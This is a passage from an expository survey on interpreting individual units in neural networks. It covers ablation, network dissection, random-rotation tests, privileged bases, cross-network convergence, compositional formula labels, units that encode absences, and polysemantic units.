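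Research since 2025 has mainly produced better tests. *Conditional Co-Ablation (2026)* studies transformers, the networks behind most language models. It proves that no score taken from the intact network, such as a unit's activation or the effect of removing it alone, can tell a backup unit from an inert one. The solution is to remove the main unit first and then measure the candidate again. Suppose removing the main unit alone lowers performance by 5 points, because the backup partly takes over, and removing the backup alone has no effect. If removing both lowers performance by 30 points, removing the backup now accounts for a further 25 points. For an inert unit, the further drop would be 0.

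*Who Does What in Deep Learning? (2025)* uses Shapley values, a method from game theory, to divide the credit for a network's performance among its units. The method removes many combinations of units and averages how much each unit adds when it joins the remaining ones. If either of two units is enough to solve a task, each gets half the credit, whereas removing one unit at a time would give neither any credit. A unit that never adds anything gets exactly 0. The number of combinations doubles with each added unit, so researchers can only sample them for a layer of 256 units.

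Removing a single unit can understate the importance of the feature it carries. In a language-model experiment in *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer (2026)*, removing the output of one unit that separates function words from content words changed prediction error by less than 0.001 nats. Removing the corresponding direction from the whole layer, and so from every unit that carried the feature, increased the error 148 times as much as removing a random direction of the same size. The paper describes the single unit's small effect as "redundancy, not irrelevance".

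Ablation can also exaggerate a unit's role. Hu and colleagues cite zebra finches, which stop singing properly as soon as researchers silence a certain brain region but recover after permanent damage to it. The sudden silencing disturbs other regions that depend on the silenced one. In a network, zero may be an unusual value for a unit, so ablation may do damage by giving the next layer a strange input rather than by removing information. Morcos and colleagues therefore tried fixing units at their average activation, but found this more harmful than setting them to zero, possibly because their units were silent most of the time. The choice of replacement value can reverse a conclusion. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable? (2026)*, setting neurons in a language model to zero and replacing their activations with values from other inputs gave completely different answers about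 the same neurons.

### Which unmatched units the noise reading fits

None of these newer tests has settled the question for the units that network dissection leaves unmatched, but the older figures give a rough bound for AlexNet. For more than half of the 256 units in the last convolutional layer, so at least 129, removing the unit lowered accuracy on some class by over 10 points. If that network had as many matched units as MIT CSAIL's, which had 99, then at least 30 of the units with large effects were unmatched, and these were neither dead nor unused. They might still be unstable, but in the examples that Zhou and colleagues show, the classes that lost accuracy fit the images that most activate the unit, which an accidental preference would not explain.

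That leaves up to 127 unmatched units in the layer whose removal lowers no class's score by more than 10 points. Some may be noise, but others may be backups or contribute a little to many classes. Removing units one at a time can't distinguish these cases. A unit should be called unused only if removing it still changes nothing after the units that might replace it have also been removed, and if the result is the same whether the researcher sets it to zero or to a typical value. For the rest, calling them noise is a guess, and a low IoU is not evidence for it.

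## What random-rotation tests show

Ablation tests whether a network uses a unit, but not whether a unit is the right thing to label. A layer of 256 units produces 256 numbers at each position of an image. Researchers call any weighted sum of these numbers a direction, and a single unit is the direction that puts all the weight on one number. If most directions match concepts as well as units do, the choice to label units is arbitrary, and a unit's failure to match a concept means no more than a random direction's failure would.

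Christian Szegedy and colleagues came close to this view in 2013. In terms of meaning, they found "no distinction between individual high level units and random linear combinations" of them. Bau and colleagues took this as the default assumption when they introduced network dissection, and compared it with a rival. On the default view, units match concepts because most directions do. On the rival view, few directions match concepts, and units do because training produces a special set of axes that aligns single units with meaningful factors.

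### Rotating a layer of AlexNet

To decide between the two views, Bau and colleagues took an AlexNet trained on Places, replaced the 256 units of its last convolutional layer with 256 random combinations of them, and dissected the result. They took the weights from a random orthogonal matrix Q, in which each row holds the 256 weights of one new unit. In an orthogonal matrix, the squared weights in each row add up to 1 and any two rows are at right angles, so Q rotates the activations without stretching them. They drew Q uniformly from all possible rotations, so that it favoured no direction.

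The rotated layer carries the same information as the original, because the transposed matrix Qᵀ undoes the rotation. If the network computes g(f(x)), where f is everything up to the layer and g is everything after it, then g′(r) = g(Qᵀr) gives the same answer from the rotated activations r = Qf(x). The images, the dictionary and the scoring rule also stay the same. So if concepts lie along most directions, the rotated layer should match about as many concepts as before, though perhaps different ones. It matched 80% fewer, which would leave about 12 for a layer with the 61 concepts in MIT CSAIL's list.

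Bau and colleagues also computed fractional rotations Q^α, which move smoothly from no rotation at α = 0 to the full rotation at α = 1. The number of matched concepts fell gradually as α rose. Zhou and colleagues later repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two AlexNets, one trained on Places365, a dataset of 365 kinds of place, and the other on ImageNet. Both networks lost many concepts. The Places network lost more, which they attribute to its having matched more concepts before rotation.

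Zhou and colleagues tested whether a network could learn to use the rotated layer, because an equation that undoes the rotation does not prove this. They froze the lower layers of a Places365 AlexNet and retrained the three upper layers from new random weights, once on the original activations and once on rotated ones. Accuracy rose from 50.3% before retraining to 51.9% with the original activations and 51.7% with the rotated ones. The rotated activations were almost exactly as useful for recognising places, although they matched far fewer concepts.

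This is strong evidence against the default view for AlexNet. The earlier finding probably came from a weaker check, since people who look only at a direction's top images can find a theme in many random combinations, such as the "head" combination described earlier. But the test compares units only with random directions, so it doesn't show that units are the best place to look for concepts. The scoring rule may also account for part of the 80%. Rotated activations can be negative, but dissection uses only the highest values, so a combination that marks lamps by being lowest on them would count as unmatched.

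### From two units to 256

Suppose a layer has two units and the images contain 10,000 pixels, of which 50 show a lamp and another 50 a bed. Unit 1 is active only on the lamp pixels, with values spread evenly between 5 and 15. Unit 2 responds to the bed pixels in the same way. The top 0.5% of each unit is 50 pixels, so both are perfect detectors with an IoU of 1. A rotation by 45 degrees turns their activations *a*₁ and *a*₂ into two mixtures:

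*r*₁ = (*a*₁ + *a*₂)/√2 and *r*₂ = (*a*₂ − *a*₁)/√2

| Pixel | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Mixture 1 | Mixture 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average lamp pixel | 10 | 0 | 7.1 | −7.1 |
| Average bed pixel | 0 | 10 | 7.1 | 7.1 |
| Any other pixel | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Mixture 1 cannot separate lamps from beds. Its 50 most active pixels are 25 lamp pixels and 25 bed pixels, so its IoU for either concept is 25/(50 + 50 − 25), or 0.33. Mixture 2 is still a perfect bed detector. The rotation loses no information, since (*r*₁ − *r*₂)/√2 gives back unit 1 exactly. Both mixtures are well above the 0.04 cut-off, so rotating two units barely affects the count.

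A rotation of 256 units does much more damage, because each mixture combines all of them. The squared weights add up to 1, so a typical weight is about 1/16 in size, and half of the weights are negative. Suppose a perfect lamp unit has an activation of 10 on lamp pixels, and 25 other units, a different set at each pixel, have an activation of 4. With a weight of 1/16, the lamp unit adds only about 0.6 to a lamp pixel, while the other units' combined contribution has a standard deviation of about 1.2 across pixels. If lamps cover 0.5% of the pixels and the sums roughly follow a bell curve, that mixture's IoU for lamps is about 0.01. The lamp unit's largest weight in any of the 256 mixtures, ignoring sign, is usually just under 0.2. If that weight is positive, the mixture's IoU is about 0.08 and it still matches.

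A perfect detector may therefore leave one weak detector after rotation. But real matched units score only between 0.04 and about 0.3 before rotation, so for most concepts even the highest-scoring mixture should fail to match. This is consistent with a layer losing most, but not all, of its concepts.

### What follows for a unit without a match

Dozens of concepts had detectors in the original AlexNet layer, and almost all of them lost their detectors when the layer was rotated. Multiplying the rotated activations by one fixed matrix restores all the original detectors. A unit's failure to match any concept is therefore evidence about only one direction in the layer. It doesn't show that the layer lacks human concepts or has learned unfamiliar ones instead.

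The 80% drop doesn't show that the units unmatched before the rotation are noise either. The count includes only units that match a concept in the dictionary, so scrambling the 157 unmatched units in a layer like MIT CSAIL's can't lower it. If one of them responded precisely to the legs of wooden stools, or to a pattern without a name, the rotation would destroy that preference just as thoroughly, but the loss wouldn't change the number of detectors.

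Researchers could still use rotation as a baseline for these units' scores. The best scores of thousands of random combinations would show how high an IoU can arise by chance in a given layer. If random combinations rarely exceeded 0.02 for any concept, the score of unit 159, the near miss for "waterfall", would be evidence of a real preference, but not if they often reached 0.035. Bau, Zhou and colleagues compared how many concepts passed a fixed cut-off, which doesn't answer this question.

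### Why single units can be special

A layer's units form a basis, which is a set of axes that can describe every possible activation of the layer. A basis is privileged if something in the network's design or training makes its axes likely to be more meaningful than arbitrary directions. The most obvious cause is a nonlinearity applied to each unit separately, such as ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero.

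Suppose two units have the values (3, −1) before ReLU and (3, 0) after it. Rotating the original values by the 45 degrees used above gives (1.4, −2.8), which ReLU turns into (1.4, 0). Rotating back gives (1, 1) instead of (3, 0). The rotation has changed which information ReLU discards, and no later layer can fully repair that. In a network without nonlinearities, the next layer could include the reverse rotation in its weights.

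In *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022) worked out which changes to a layer before a nonlinearity can be reversed after it. For ReLU, the only such changes are reordering the units and multiplying each by a positive number. The units' own axes, pointing either way, are the only directions that all these changes map onto one another. Without a nonlinearity, any invertible mixing of the units is allowed.

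This explains why the retraining control with AlexNet worked. Zhou and colleagues applied their rotation after the ReLU, just before a layer that could learn to undo it. Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023), in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, applied theirs before the ReLU. They started from a small convolutional network with 92% accuracy on CIFAR-10, rotated the first layer's values, froze that layer and retrained the rest, then did the same with each layer in turn. Even after retraining, the error rose about as much as if the frozen layers had kept random weights, and the increase was larger for later layers. In a similar earlier experiment, Godfrey and colleagues also reordered and rescaled the units at random as a control, and accuracy after retraining fell much less than it did with rotation.

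These experiments show that a trained network depends on its axes, but not that training moves meaningful patterns onto them. Bird (2025), in *The Spotlight Resonance Method*, tested whether the nonlinearity causes activations to gather around particular axes. He trained small autoencoders, networks that compress an image and then reconstruct it, using activation functions that act along directions other than the units. In one, a layer of 24 units had 48 such directions. He swept a cone through activation space and counted the activations inside it at each angle. Activations clustered around the activation function's directions rather than the units, and only in the trained networks. Bird had removed the activation function directly before the measured layer, so the clustering came from what the earlier weights had learned.

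This is good causal evidence, although the networks were tiny and the effect was uneven. The cone contained about 90% of the data along some directions and almost none along others. Clustering also doesn't show that a direction has a human meaning, and Bird treats it only as a suggestion that single axes might represent single concepts.

### Layers that lose nothing when rotated

If ReLU makes units special, removing it should change the rotation test's result. Godfrey and colleagues dissected three networks trained on ImageNet. The first was a standard ResNet-50, in which each block adds its result to its input and passes the sum through ReLU. The second was a ResNet-50 without that final ReLU, and the third was a ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional design that also lacks it.

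The number of matched units in the standard ResNet-50 fell as rotation increased, as it did in AlexNet. It didn't fall in the ResNet-50 without the final ReLU, and it rose in the ConvNeXt. Single units in these layers were no more interpretable than random directions, as the old default view held. Both networks also had far fewer matched units in any basis.

An unmatched unit therefore means different things in the two kinds of layer, although network dissection reports it the same way in both. After a ReLU, units match concepts more often than random directions do, so a failure to match is at least mildly surprising and has some explanation specific to that unit. In a layer without a ReLU, most units should fail to match, and a particular failure needs no more explanation than the failure of a random direction.

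AlexNet had far fewer detectors with batch normalisation, a rescaling step. Zhou and colleagues suggest that this step smooths out differences in scale between units, which would let the network rotate its axes freely during training and so have an effect like that of a random rotation. They offer this as an untested intuition. Theory gives some reason to doubt it, because the normalised values still pass through a ReLU, which favours the units' axes. ResNet and DenseNet also use batch normalisation, and they had the most unique detectors of the networks in the study.

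### Convergence and content

*Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways a privileged axis can be special, convergence and content. An axis converges if it recurs in independently trained systems, such as two networks with different starting weights. It has content, in the paper's sense, if it matches a feature that people can name. Network dissection tests only content. Testing for convergence requires no dictionary, because one can compare two units' responses to the same images without knowing what either unit responds to.

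The distinction matters most for units that match nothing in the dictionary. They have no content by the dictionary's standard, but they may still converge, meaning that units with the same pattern of responses appear in several separately trained networks. If they did, the pattern could hardly be an accident of one training run, even if nobody could interpret it.

Zhou and colleagues trained three AlexNets from different random weights and found similar numbers of unique detectors and matched units in all three. The share of unmatched units is therefore fairly reproducible, but this does not show that the networks converged on the same features, because both matched and unmatched units could respond to different things in each network.

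Khosla and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, compared the units directly. For two layers of equal size, their score pairs each unit in one layer with a unit in the other so that the average correlation between partners is as high as possible. If the sizes differ, a unit may be split among several partners. Khosla and Williams then gradually rotated one of the layers and recomputed the score. Rotation should lower the score if the networks agree on the axes, but make no difference if they agree only on the overall arrangement of the data and each picks its axes arbitrarily.

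It fell for two ResNet20s trained on CIFAR-10 from different starting weights, in both an early and a late layer. It also fell for a ResNet20 paired with a VGG16, and for a network trained on CIFAR-10 paired with one trained on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with a hundred classes. Khosla and Williams point out that most hidden units have no evident meaning but still affect performance, so a comparison that needs no labels can include them.

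Brown and colleagues got a less encouraging result with a similar measure. They looked for the best one-to-one pairing between the units of two ResNet20s trained from different starting weights. The correlation between paired units stayed well below 1 and barely changed when they made the networks up to 32 times wider. For all but the narrowest networks, the correlation was higher between two untrained networks than between two trained ones. They conclude that networks do not arrive at one shared basis.

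The two results are compatible because the studies used different baselines. Khosla and Williams asked whether units agree more than rotated units do, while Brown and colleagues asked whether units agree almost perfectly, or more than they did before training. Units in untrained networks probably correlate well across networks because random filters respond mostly to simple things such as brightness, which any two networks share. Training makes units more specialised, and two networks can specialise differently while still agreeing more along their units than along random directions.

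Godfrey and colleagues joined the early layers of one small CIFAR-10 network to the later layers of another, using a connection that could only reorder and rescale units. At most layers, the joined network's accuracy was less than about 10 percentage points below the original 91.3%. With a connection that could mix units freely, accuracy dropped by almost nothing. So a large part of what separately trained networks learn sits on corresponding units, but the rest lies along different combinations of units in each network. Some units that match no dictionary concept could belong to that remainder.

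Brown and colleagues also trained a ConvNeXt on CIFAR-10, copied its first two blocks into a second network, and trained only the second network's remaining layers, starting from new random weights. The units in the two networks' later layers then corresponded much more closely, and the same procedure worked for a vision transformer. Which unit carries a pattern therefore depends partly on the earlier layers.

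### Brains, and whether shared axes help

Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025; published in *Nature Human Behaviour*, 2026) applied the same idea to brains in *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*. They found that axes were consistent across people, across networks with different designs and training goals, and between brain systems and networks trained on the same sense, such as vision. Nobody had assigned human meanings to the networks' axes, so shared axes don't have to come from human labels. The researchers also report that these axes keep fewer neurons active, need less downstream wiring, and improve generalisation under biologically realistic constraints.

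Srivastava, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks*, tested whether shared axes help a network do its task. They trained 180 networks on CIFAR-10 while pushing one layer either towards or away from the axes of a reference network. At every layer, the networks pushed towards the reference classified images more accurately than those pushed away, and the gap grew with depth. They take this as support for the axes being useful. But their alignment score depends on the overall arrangement of the activations as well as on individual units, so pushing a network away from the reference may also have worsened its arrangement. A cleaner test would keep the arrangement fixed and change only the axes.

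*Contravariance Theory* (2026) offers a theoretical explanation in which privileged axes arise from the constraints of a task. For hard tasks, good performance alone would then force networks to agree unit by unit. This may not contradict the weak correspondence that Brown and colleagues saw, because the theory concerns minimal solutions to hard tasks, and a very wide network trained on ten classes of small photographs has much more capacity than it needs.

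### Partial agreement in twelve language models

De Varda and colleagues ran the most detailed test of both convergence and content, using 12 language models from six families. They looked at the residual stream, a running total that each layer adds its output to and later layers read from. No nonlinearity acts on its units one by one, so it would not be surprising if its axes were arbitrary.

They gave each model 627 sentences. For every unit in one model, they used some of the sentences to find the most strongly correlated unit in the other, then measured each pair's correlation on the held-out sentences. They repeated this with rotated versions of the second model, keeping the same reference model throughout. The average correlation was 0.27 with the original axes and 0.25 after a full random rotation. This difference is small, but the original axes gave the higher correlation in all 12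 pairs of models. Even two copies of the same model trained from different starting weights reached only 0.30.

Their matching rule lets several units share a partner. Khosla and Williams had criticised such rules because they make a layer with many units look similar to almost anything. In their example, two small networks with nothing in common each match a larger third network perfectly. This makes the level of 0.27 harder to trust, since a wider model offers more candidates. It matters less for the gap of 0.02, because rotation leaves the number of candidates unchanged.

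To test content, de Varda and colleagues used five sets of linguistic features, including grammatical correctness and ratings of how strongly people connect a word with each sense. The original axes again gave higher correlations than rotated ones, by 0.018 to 0.054 on average. They did better in 9 to 12 of the 12 models, depending on the feature. A full rotation also lowered the average correlation with brain activity recorded while people read the same sentences, from 0.065 to 0.054 in one experiment and from 0.071 to 0.052 in another.

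They then searched for the best possible rotation instead of a random one. On every target and for every model, the best rotation did better than the original axes, usually by a wide margin. One shared rotation did about as well across all 16 feature tasks as a separate rotation for each. They call the original axes "partially canonical". These axes carry more meaning than arbitrary directions but much less than the best directions in the same layer. A unit in such a layer can match no concept even when another direction matches one well.

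According to de Varda and colleagues, the original axes of the vision networks and sensory cortex in the 2026 work by Khosla and colleagues come much closer to the best rotation than those of language models do. The gap in language models is therefore a poor guide to its size in AlexNet. De Varda and colleagues suggest that language may force each unit to serve many purposes at once. This mixing is relevant to superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has units.

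Most of the effect arises during training. Across five sizes of one model family, the advantage of the original axes over rotated ones averaged 0.003 at the start, not distinguishable from zero, and 0.014 at the end. Most of the increase came late, after roughly 60 billion tokens (pieces of text). The theory based on nonlinearities doesn't predict any advantage in the residual stream. De Varda and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that the cause is Adam, a widely used training algorithm that adjusts each weight on its own scale and so treats individual units differently from mixtures of them.

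### Averages and individual unmatched units

All of these convergence scores are averages over a layer or more, so they don't show whether unmatched units recur less reliably than matched ones. Suppose that 99 of 256 units match a concept. If those units have a correlation of 0.6 with their partners in another network and the 157 unmatched units only 0.1, the average is 0.29. The average is the same if every unit has a correlation of 0.29. In the first case the unmatched units may well be accidental, while in the second they recur as reliably as the tree and lamp detectors. None of these studies reports recurrence separately for matched and unmatched units.

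Such a comparison would need only a few networks trained from different starting weights, the Broden scores for one of them, and rotated copies as a baseline. An unmatched unit that recurs well above the rotated baseline is very unlikely to be noise, although networks trained on the same images can also learn the same pattern from flaws in those images. A unit that doesn't recur may still be meaningful, because another network may represent the same pattern with a combination of units.

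## Units described by combinations or absences of listed concepts

Network dissection labels each unit with at most one concept. A unit that responds to tennis courts, baseball fields and bullrings may overlap too little with any one of them to match, even though the pattern is clear and the dictionary contains all three concepts. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, tested how much this limit matters by allowing labels to be logical formulas.

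### From one concept to a formula

Mu and Andreas studied the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained to recognise places, which has 512 units. Their dictionary held 1,105 scenes, objects, parts and colours from Broden. They kept network dissection's active regions and IoU score, but compared each active region with the pixels that match a logical formula of concepts. The formula "water OR river" matches every pixel with either label, and "bed AND bedroom" matches only the bed pixels in pictures of bedrooms. "(water OR river) AND NOT blue" matches the water and river pixels that are not blue.

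Concepts in this dictionary can be joined by OR, AND, or AND NOT, which gives about 12 billion formulas of three concepts, counting different orders separately. Mu and Andreas therefore used beam search, which first scores each concept on its own and keeps the ten best. It then joins each of these ten to every concept in the dictionary in all three ways, scores the resulting formulas (about 33,000), and again keeps the ten best. It repeats this until the formulas reach a set length.

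The average IoU of the best label rose from 0.059 with one concept to 0.099 with up to ten, and hardly at all beyond that. The average doesn't show how many units crossed the 0.04 cut-off, but Mu and Andreas also list the layer's first 40 units without selecting among them. In this small sample, 14 units score below 0.04 with one concept. Only two of them, units 34 and 35, still do with formulas of three concepts, and they stay below it even with ten, at 0.034 and 0.039.

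Formulas that combine concepts also correct labels that had passed the matching threshold. Network dissection labels unit 106 "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. The best three-concept formula has an IoU of 0.12, and the best ten-concept formula has 0.17. The ten-concept formula includes bullrings, pitches, baseball fields and several kinds of court, and excludes football fields and railings. The unit detects sports fields in general, and "bullring" was only the closest single concept in the dictionary.

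Single labels also hide differences between units. Network dissection gave the label "pool table" to 15 units in this layer and "house" to 12. Only 42% of the labels applied to just one unit, compared with 97% of three-concept formulas. Mu and Andreas take this as a sign that the units are highly specialised. This is weak evidence because, with billions of formulas available, two units that respond to nearly the same thing will rarely receive the same one.

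### Unrelated words for one visual property

Mu and Andreas inspected 128 randomly chosen units together with their ten-concept formulas. They judged that 88 (69%) had learned a meaningful combination and that 40 (31%) were polysemantic, responding to at least some unrelated things. In 50 of the 88, the concepts were related in both meaning and appearance, such as different kinds of tower. In 28, the concepts shared an appearance but had no obvious connection in meaning. The other 10 detected a narrower version of a listed concept, such as water that is not blue.

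One of the 28 units has the formula "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape". The images that activate it suggest that it detects rows of vertical rails, which can appear on all three objects. Broden has no label for vertical rails, so the search could only return listed objects that often have them, and the resulting formula makes the unit look polysemantic.

Suppose such a unit is active on exactly the 1,000 pixels that show vertical rails. The images contain 1,200 pixels each of cradles, buses and fire escapes, and the unit is active on 80 pixels of each object. Each object alone scores 80/(1,000 + 1,200 − 80), or 0.038, so the unit is unmatched. The three joined by OR score 240/(1,000 + 3,600 − 240), or 0.055, so the unit matches. The other 760 active pixels lie on none of the three objects, perhaps on fences or gates. If the dictionary had a label for vertical rails, the unit would score 1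 on it. The OR formula is a clue to what the unit detects, but a person still has to look at the images to find the common property.

An experiment with edited photographs gives some evidence for the rails reading. Mu and Andreas pasted objects into images to test whether the network's answer would change as the formulas predicted. Pasting a cradle into a picture of a street could change the answer to "fire escape", which makes sense if the network counts rails as evidence for fire escapes. The effect depended on the cradle's size and position, and it was less reliable than pasting an igloo into a corridor, which changed the answer to "clean room".

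Most units that pass the cut-off only with a formula detect things that merely look alike or are unrelated. Of the 12 such units in the list of 40, Mu and Andreas describe at least five as detecting concepts that share only an appearance and at least four as polysemantic. Unit 27, for example, scores 0.032 for "cockpit" and 0.054 for "cockpit OR wave OR viaduct", and they describe it as a detector of dome-like things. Only two or three of the 14 units that matched poorly with one concept detect concepts related in meaning, compared with at least 13 of the 26 that matched well. One of these poor matches is unit 22, which scores 0.035 for "river" and detects bridges. A formula can therefore lift most poor matches above the cut-off, but in this sample it seldom gives a description that a reader could use without seeing the pictures.

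### How much a longer formula proves

A formula that passes the cut-off is weaker evidence than a single word that does. Makinwa, La Rosa and Capobianco (2021), in *Detection Accuracy for Evaluating Compositional Explanations of Units*, object that IoU is used both to select the formula and to grade it, so longer formulas score higher by design. Adding a concept with OR raises the score whenever the ratio of its active pixels to its inactive ones is higher than the current IoU, provided that it doesn't overlap with the concepts already in the formula. Such a concept is therefore easier to find when the unit's score is low. For the imaginary rails unit, a fourth object with 80 active and 1,120 inactive pixels has a ratio of 0.071, so adding it raises the score from 0.055 to 0.058.

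A unit is active on 0.5% of all pixels, so at a score of 0.03, adding a concept helps only if the unit is active on that concept's pixels about six times as often as on the average pixel. Among more than a thousand concepts, some of which occur in only a few images, several may reach that level by chance. Researchers therefore can't apply the 0.04 cut-off for single concepts to formulas, because a search among billions of candidates will find high scores by chance more often than a search among 1,105. Mu and Andreas did not report scoring the chosen formulas on images that the search had not used.

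Many rules can fail such a test. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) applies one to the units of sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to rewrite another model's activations as a few active features. In a random sample of these units, 79% received a rule but only 26% passed the test on held-out data. These units respond to text, so the figures can't be transferred to image networks.

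Makinwa and colleagues propose another measure, detection accuracy, which is the share of images containing the described thing in which the unit's active region overlaps it. On IoU, three-concept formulas scored higher than single words for 99.8% of the units in a ResNet-18. On detection accuracy, formulas scored higher for only 43% of the units and single words for 56%. In AlexNet, formulas also scored higher on detection accuracy, for 61% of the units.

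Detection accuracy is itself biased towards narrow labels. Suppose a unit detects 12 of 20 bullrings and 90 of 180 tennis courts, and that no image contains both. "Bullring" scores 60%, while "bullring OR tennis court" scores only 102/200, or 51%, although it describes the unit better. Oikarinen and colleagues found the same fault in precision, a closely related measure, which does not distinguish "dog" from "pet" for a unit that responds to dogs and cats. So 43% is probably too low an estimate of the share of units that formulas describe better, and 99.8% is too high.

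Beam search does not always find the best formula. La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, estimate that checking every formula of three concepts would take about 400 million hours. They devised a search that rules out most formulas without scoring them but is still guaranteed to return the best one, in about an hour and a half per unit on Broden. Beam search returned a different formula for 9% of the sampled units in a ResNet18, 23% in AlexNet and 39% in a DenseNet. For those units, the best formula scored only slightly higher (0.049 instead of 0.046 in AlexNet), so a better search would find matches for few unmatched units.

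A formula's meaning can change more than its IoU. For one unit, the formula changed from "(table OR sink) AND white" to "(white AND table) OR sink", which no longer requires the sink to be white, while the IoU rose from 0.036 to 0.040.

### What formulas leave unexplained

The average score levels off near 0.1 as formulas get longer, instead of approaching 1, because a formula has to treat all pixels with the same labels alike. If two patches both carry only the labels "sky" and "blue", and a unit is active on just one of them, no formula can separate them. In the ResNet18 units that La Rosa and colleagues examined, formulas of three concepts covered on average 15% of a unit's most active pixels, compared with 14% for single concepts.

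Mu and Andreas give three possible reasons for the remainder: noisy activations, mistakes by the unit, and concepts that Broden lacks. For example, a unit for sports fields might mistakenly fire on a green carpet, which lowers its score even though "sports field" is the right description. They also warn that a missing explanation does not prove that the network lacks the concept.

A poor fit does not show that a unit is worse. The ResNet-18 was more accurate on images that activated well-described units, but the correlation was a modest 0.31. When Mu and Andreas applied the same method to a network that judges whether one sentence follows from another, the correlation was −0.60, meaning that the network tended to be less accurate on inputs that activated well-described units. The best-described units in that network had learned shallow cues, such as the word "nobody" as a sign of contradiction.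 Whether well-described units are the useful ones depends on whether the dictionary contains the concepts that the task requires.

### Units driven by an absence

A formula such as "water AND NOT blue" seems to describe a unit that responds partly to what is missing. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing?*, give this idea a causal definition. A unit encodes the absence of a concept if adding the concept to an image, with everything else unchanged, lowers the unit's activation:

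f(x, C = 1) < f(x, C = 0)

Here f is the unit's activation, x is the rest of the image, and C is 1 if the concept is present and 0 otherwise. The concept can be any family of patterns with the same effect on the unit, whether or not it has a name.

To encode the absence of a concept, a unit needs a negative weight on an earlier unit that detects the concept and a source of positive activation, without which it would never be active. Suppose a unit subtracts the output of a spaniel detector from that of a setter detector. If an image contains a setter and the setter detector outputs 3, the unit's activation is 3. If a spaniel is added and the spaniel detector outputs 2, the activation falls to 1, so the unit encodes the presence of setters and the absence of spaniels. The positive activation can also come from an average over the previous layer or from a bias, a constant added regardless of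 the image.

Hesse and colleagues trained a tiny network to distinguish images with a green pixel from images without one. The output for "no green pixel" had a positive weight on a channel that responded to red and blue pixels and a negative weight on one that responded to green. The usual visualisation, which shows the patches that activate a unit most, contained only red and blue pixels and did not show that the output depended on green.

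Network dissection has the same limitation because it looks only at where a unit is active. It would label the setter unit "setter" and miss that spaniels suppress it. If a listed concept activates the unit, the unit can match that concept, but the label leaves out half of its function. If a bias activates the unit instead, the unit is active wherever the suppressing concept is absent, and the match fails because of the ceiling on IoU for large regions. For example, if trees cover 10% of the pixels, "NOT tree" covers the other 90%, and even a unit that this formula describes exactly can score at most about 0.006, far too low to count as a match.

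### Why NOT in a formula does not show suppression

NOT in a formula means only that the unit's active region tends not to overlap with the concept. A second unit could copy the setter detector and ignore spaniels. If no spaniel appears near a setter in the images, this unit and the setter unit are active on the same pixels, so every formula scores the same for both. Only adding a spaniel near a setter would make their activations differ.

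Some NOT clauses exclude combinations of concepts that never occur in the data set. La Rosa and Gilpin describe a unit for which beam search returned "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room". A reader would conclude that the unit ignores ball pits in dining rooms, but the data set contains none. The best formula, "(flower AND NOT dining room) OR ball pit", has the same IoU and limits the exclusion to flowers, which do occur in dining rooms.

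Hesse and colleagues tested suppression directly in networks trained on ImageNet. For every unit in the last convolutional layer, they took the 100 images that activated it most and pasted a patch of 48 × 48 pixels into a random corner of each. They used four kinds of patch: random patches, patches that activated the unit most, patches that activated it least, and patches showing the concept that followed NOT in the unit's formula. They used the last kind only on units whose formula contained a NOT, so the table gives a separate random baseline for these units.

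| Patch added to the image | VGG19 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.98 | 0.18 |
| Random | 2.68 | 0.16 |
| Most activating | 3.88 | 0.25 |
| Least activating | 0.94 | 0.03 |
| Random (units with a NOT) | 2.53 | 0.15 |
| Concept after NOT (same units) | 2.51 | 0.15 |

The concepts that followed NOT did not lower average activations more than random patches did, so the NOT clauses do not identify what suppresses a unit. The least activating patches lowered average activations by more than two thirds, and their effect differed significantly from that of random patches in all 512 units of VGG19, 2,036 of the 2,048 in ResNet-50 and 615 of 768 in a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches.

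The fact that nearly every unit passes reflects the definition as much as the networks, since almost any unit with negative weights will have some patch that lowers its activation. The measurement also exaggerates the effect in VGG19. The averages fell below zero with larger patches, so Hesse and colleagues must have measured activations before ReLU. A strongly negative response inside the patch then lowers the average over the whole image, even if the unit responds to the original object as strongly as before. ReLU removes that negative response before the next layer receives it.

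A test on the network's answers is more informative. For each image that the ResNet-50 classified correctly, Hesse and colleagues found the unit that contributed most and pasted its eight least activating patches near the border. The answer changed in 84% of cases, compared with 8% for random patches. Suppression did not cause most of these changes, since a patch showing another animal is also evidence for that animal. When they allowed the patches only to lower activations, the answer changed in 8.2% of cases, compared with 3.5% for random patches. Suppression by itself therefore changed only about one answer in twenty more than random patches did. The patches came from one unit per image, so the combined effect of all the units may be larger.

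An experiment with photographs of skin lesions gives evidence that a network can rely on the absence of a feature. Hesse and colleagues added a coloured patch to every benign training image and to no malignant one, then trained the network not to use the patch as evidence for "benign". The network recognised only 17% of malignant lesions when the test images contained a patch, compared with 88% when they did not, because it had learned to treat a missing patch as a sign of malignancy. When training also penalised the network for using the patch's absence, it recognised 43% of malignant lesions in images with a patch.

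In the ImageNet networks, the concepts that suppressed a unit often came from classes similar to the one it supports. For example, one ResNet-50 unit responded to Border Collies and was least active for Leonbergers, another breed of dog. Hesse and colleagues chose three consistent patches out of eight for each example. The full sets for two of the units showed several different concepts, so the concepts that suppress a unit can be as mixed as those that activate it.

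## Polysemantic units and superposition

Some units respond to things that seem to have nothing in common. InceptionV1, an image network also known as GoogLeNet, has a unit that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Unlike the unit for vertical rails, it does not seem to detect a shared property. *What are polysemantic neurons*, an introductory page on the forum LessWrong, considers sleekness as a possible shared property. A unit that detected sleekness should also respond to snakes and ferrets, but researchers who tested units like this one found that they responded only to cats and cars.

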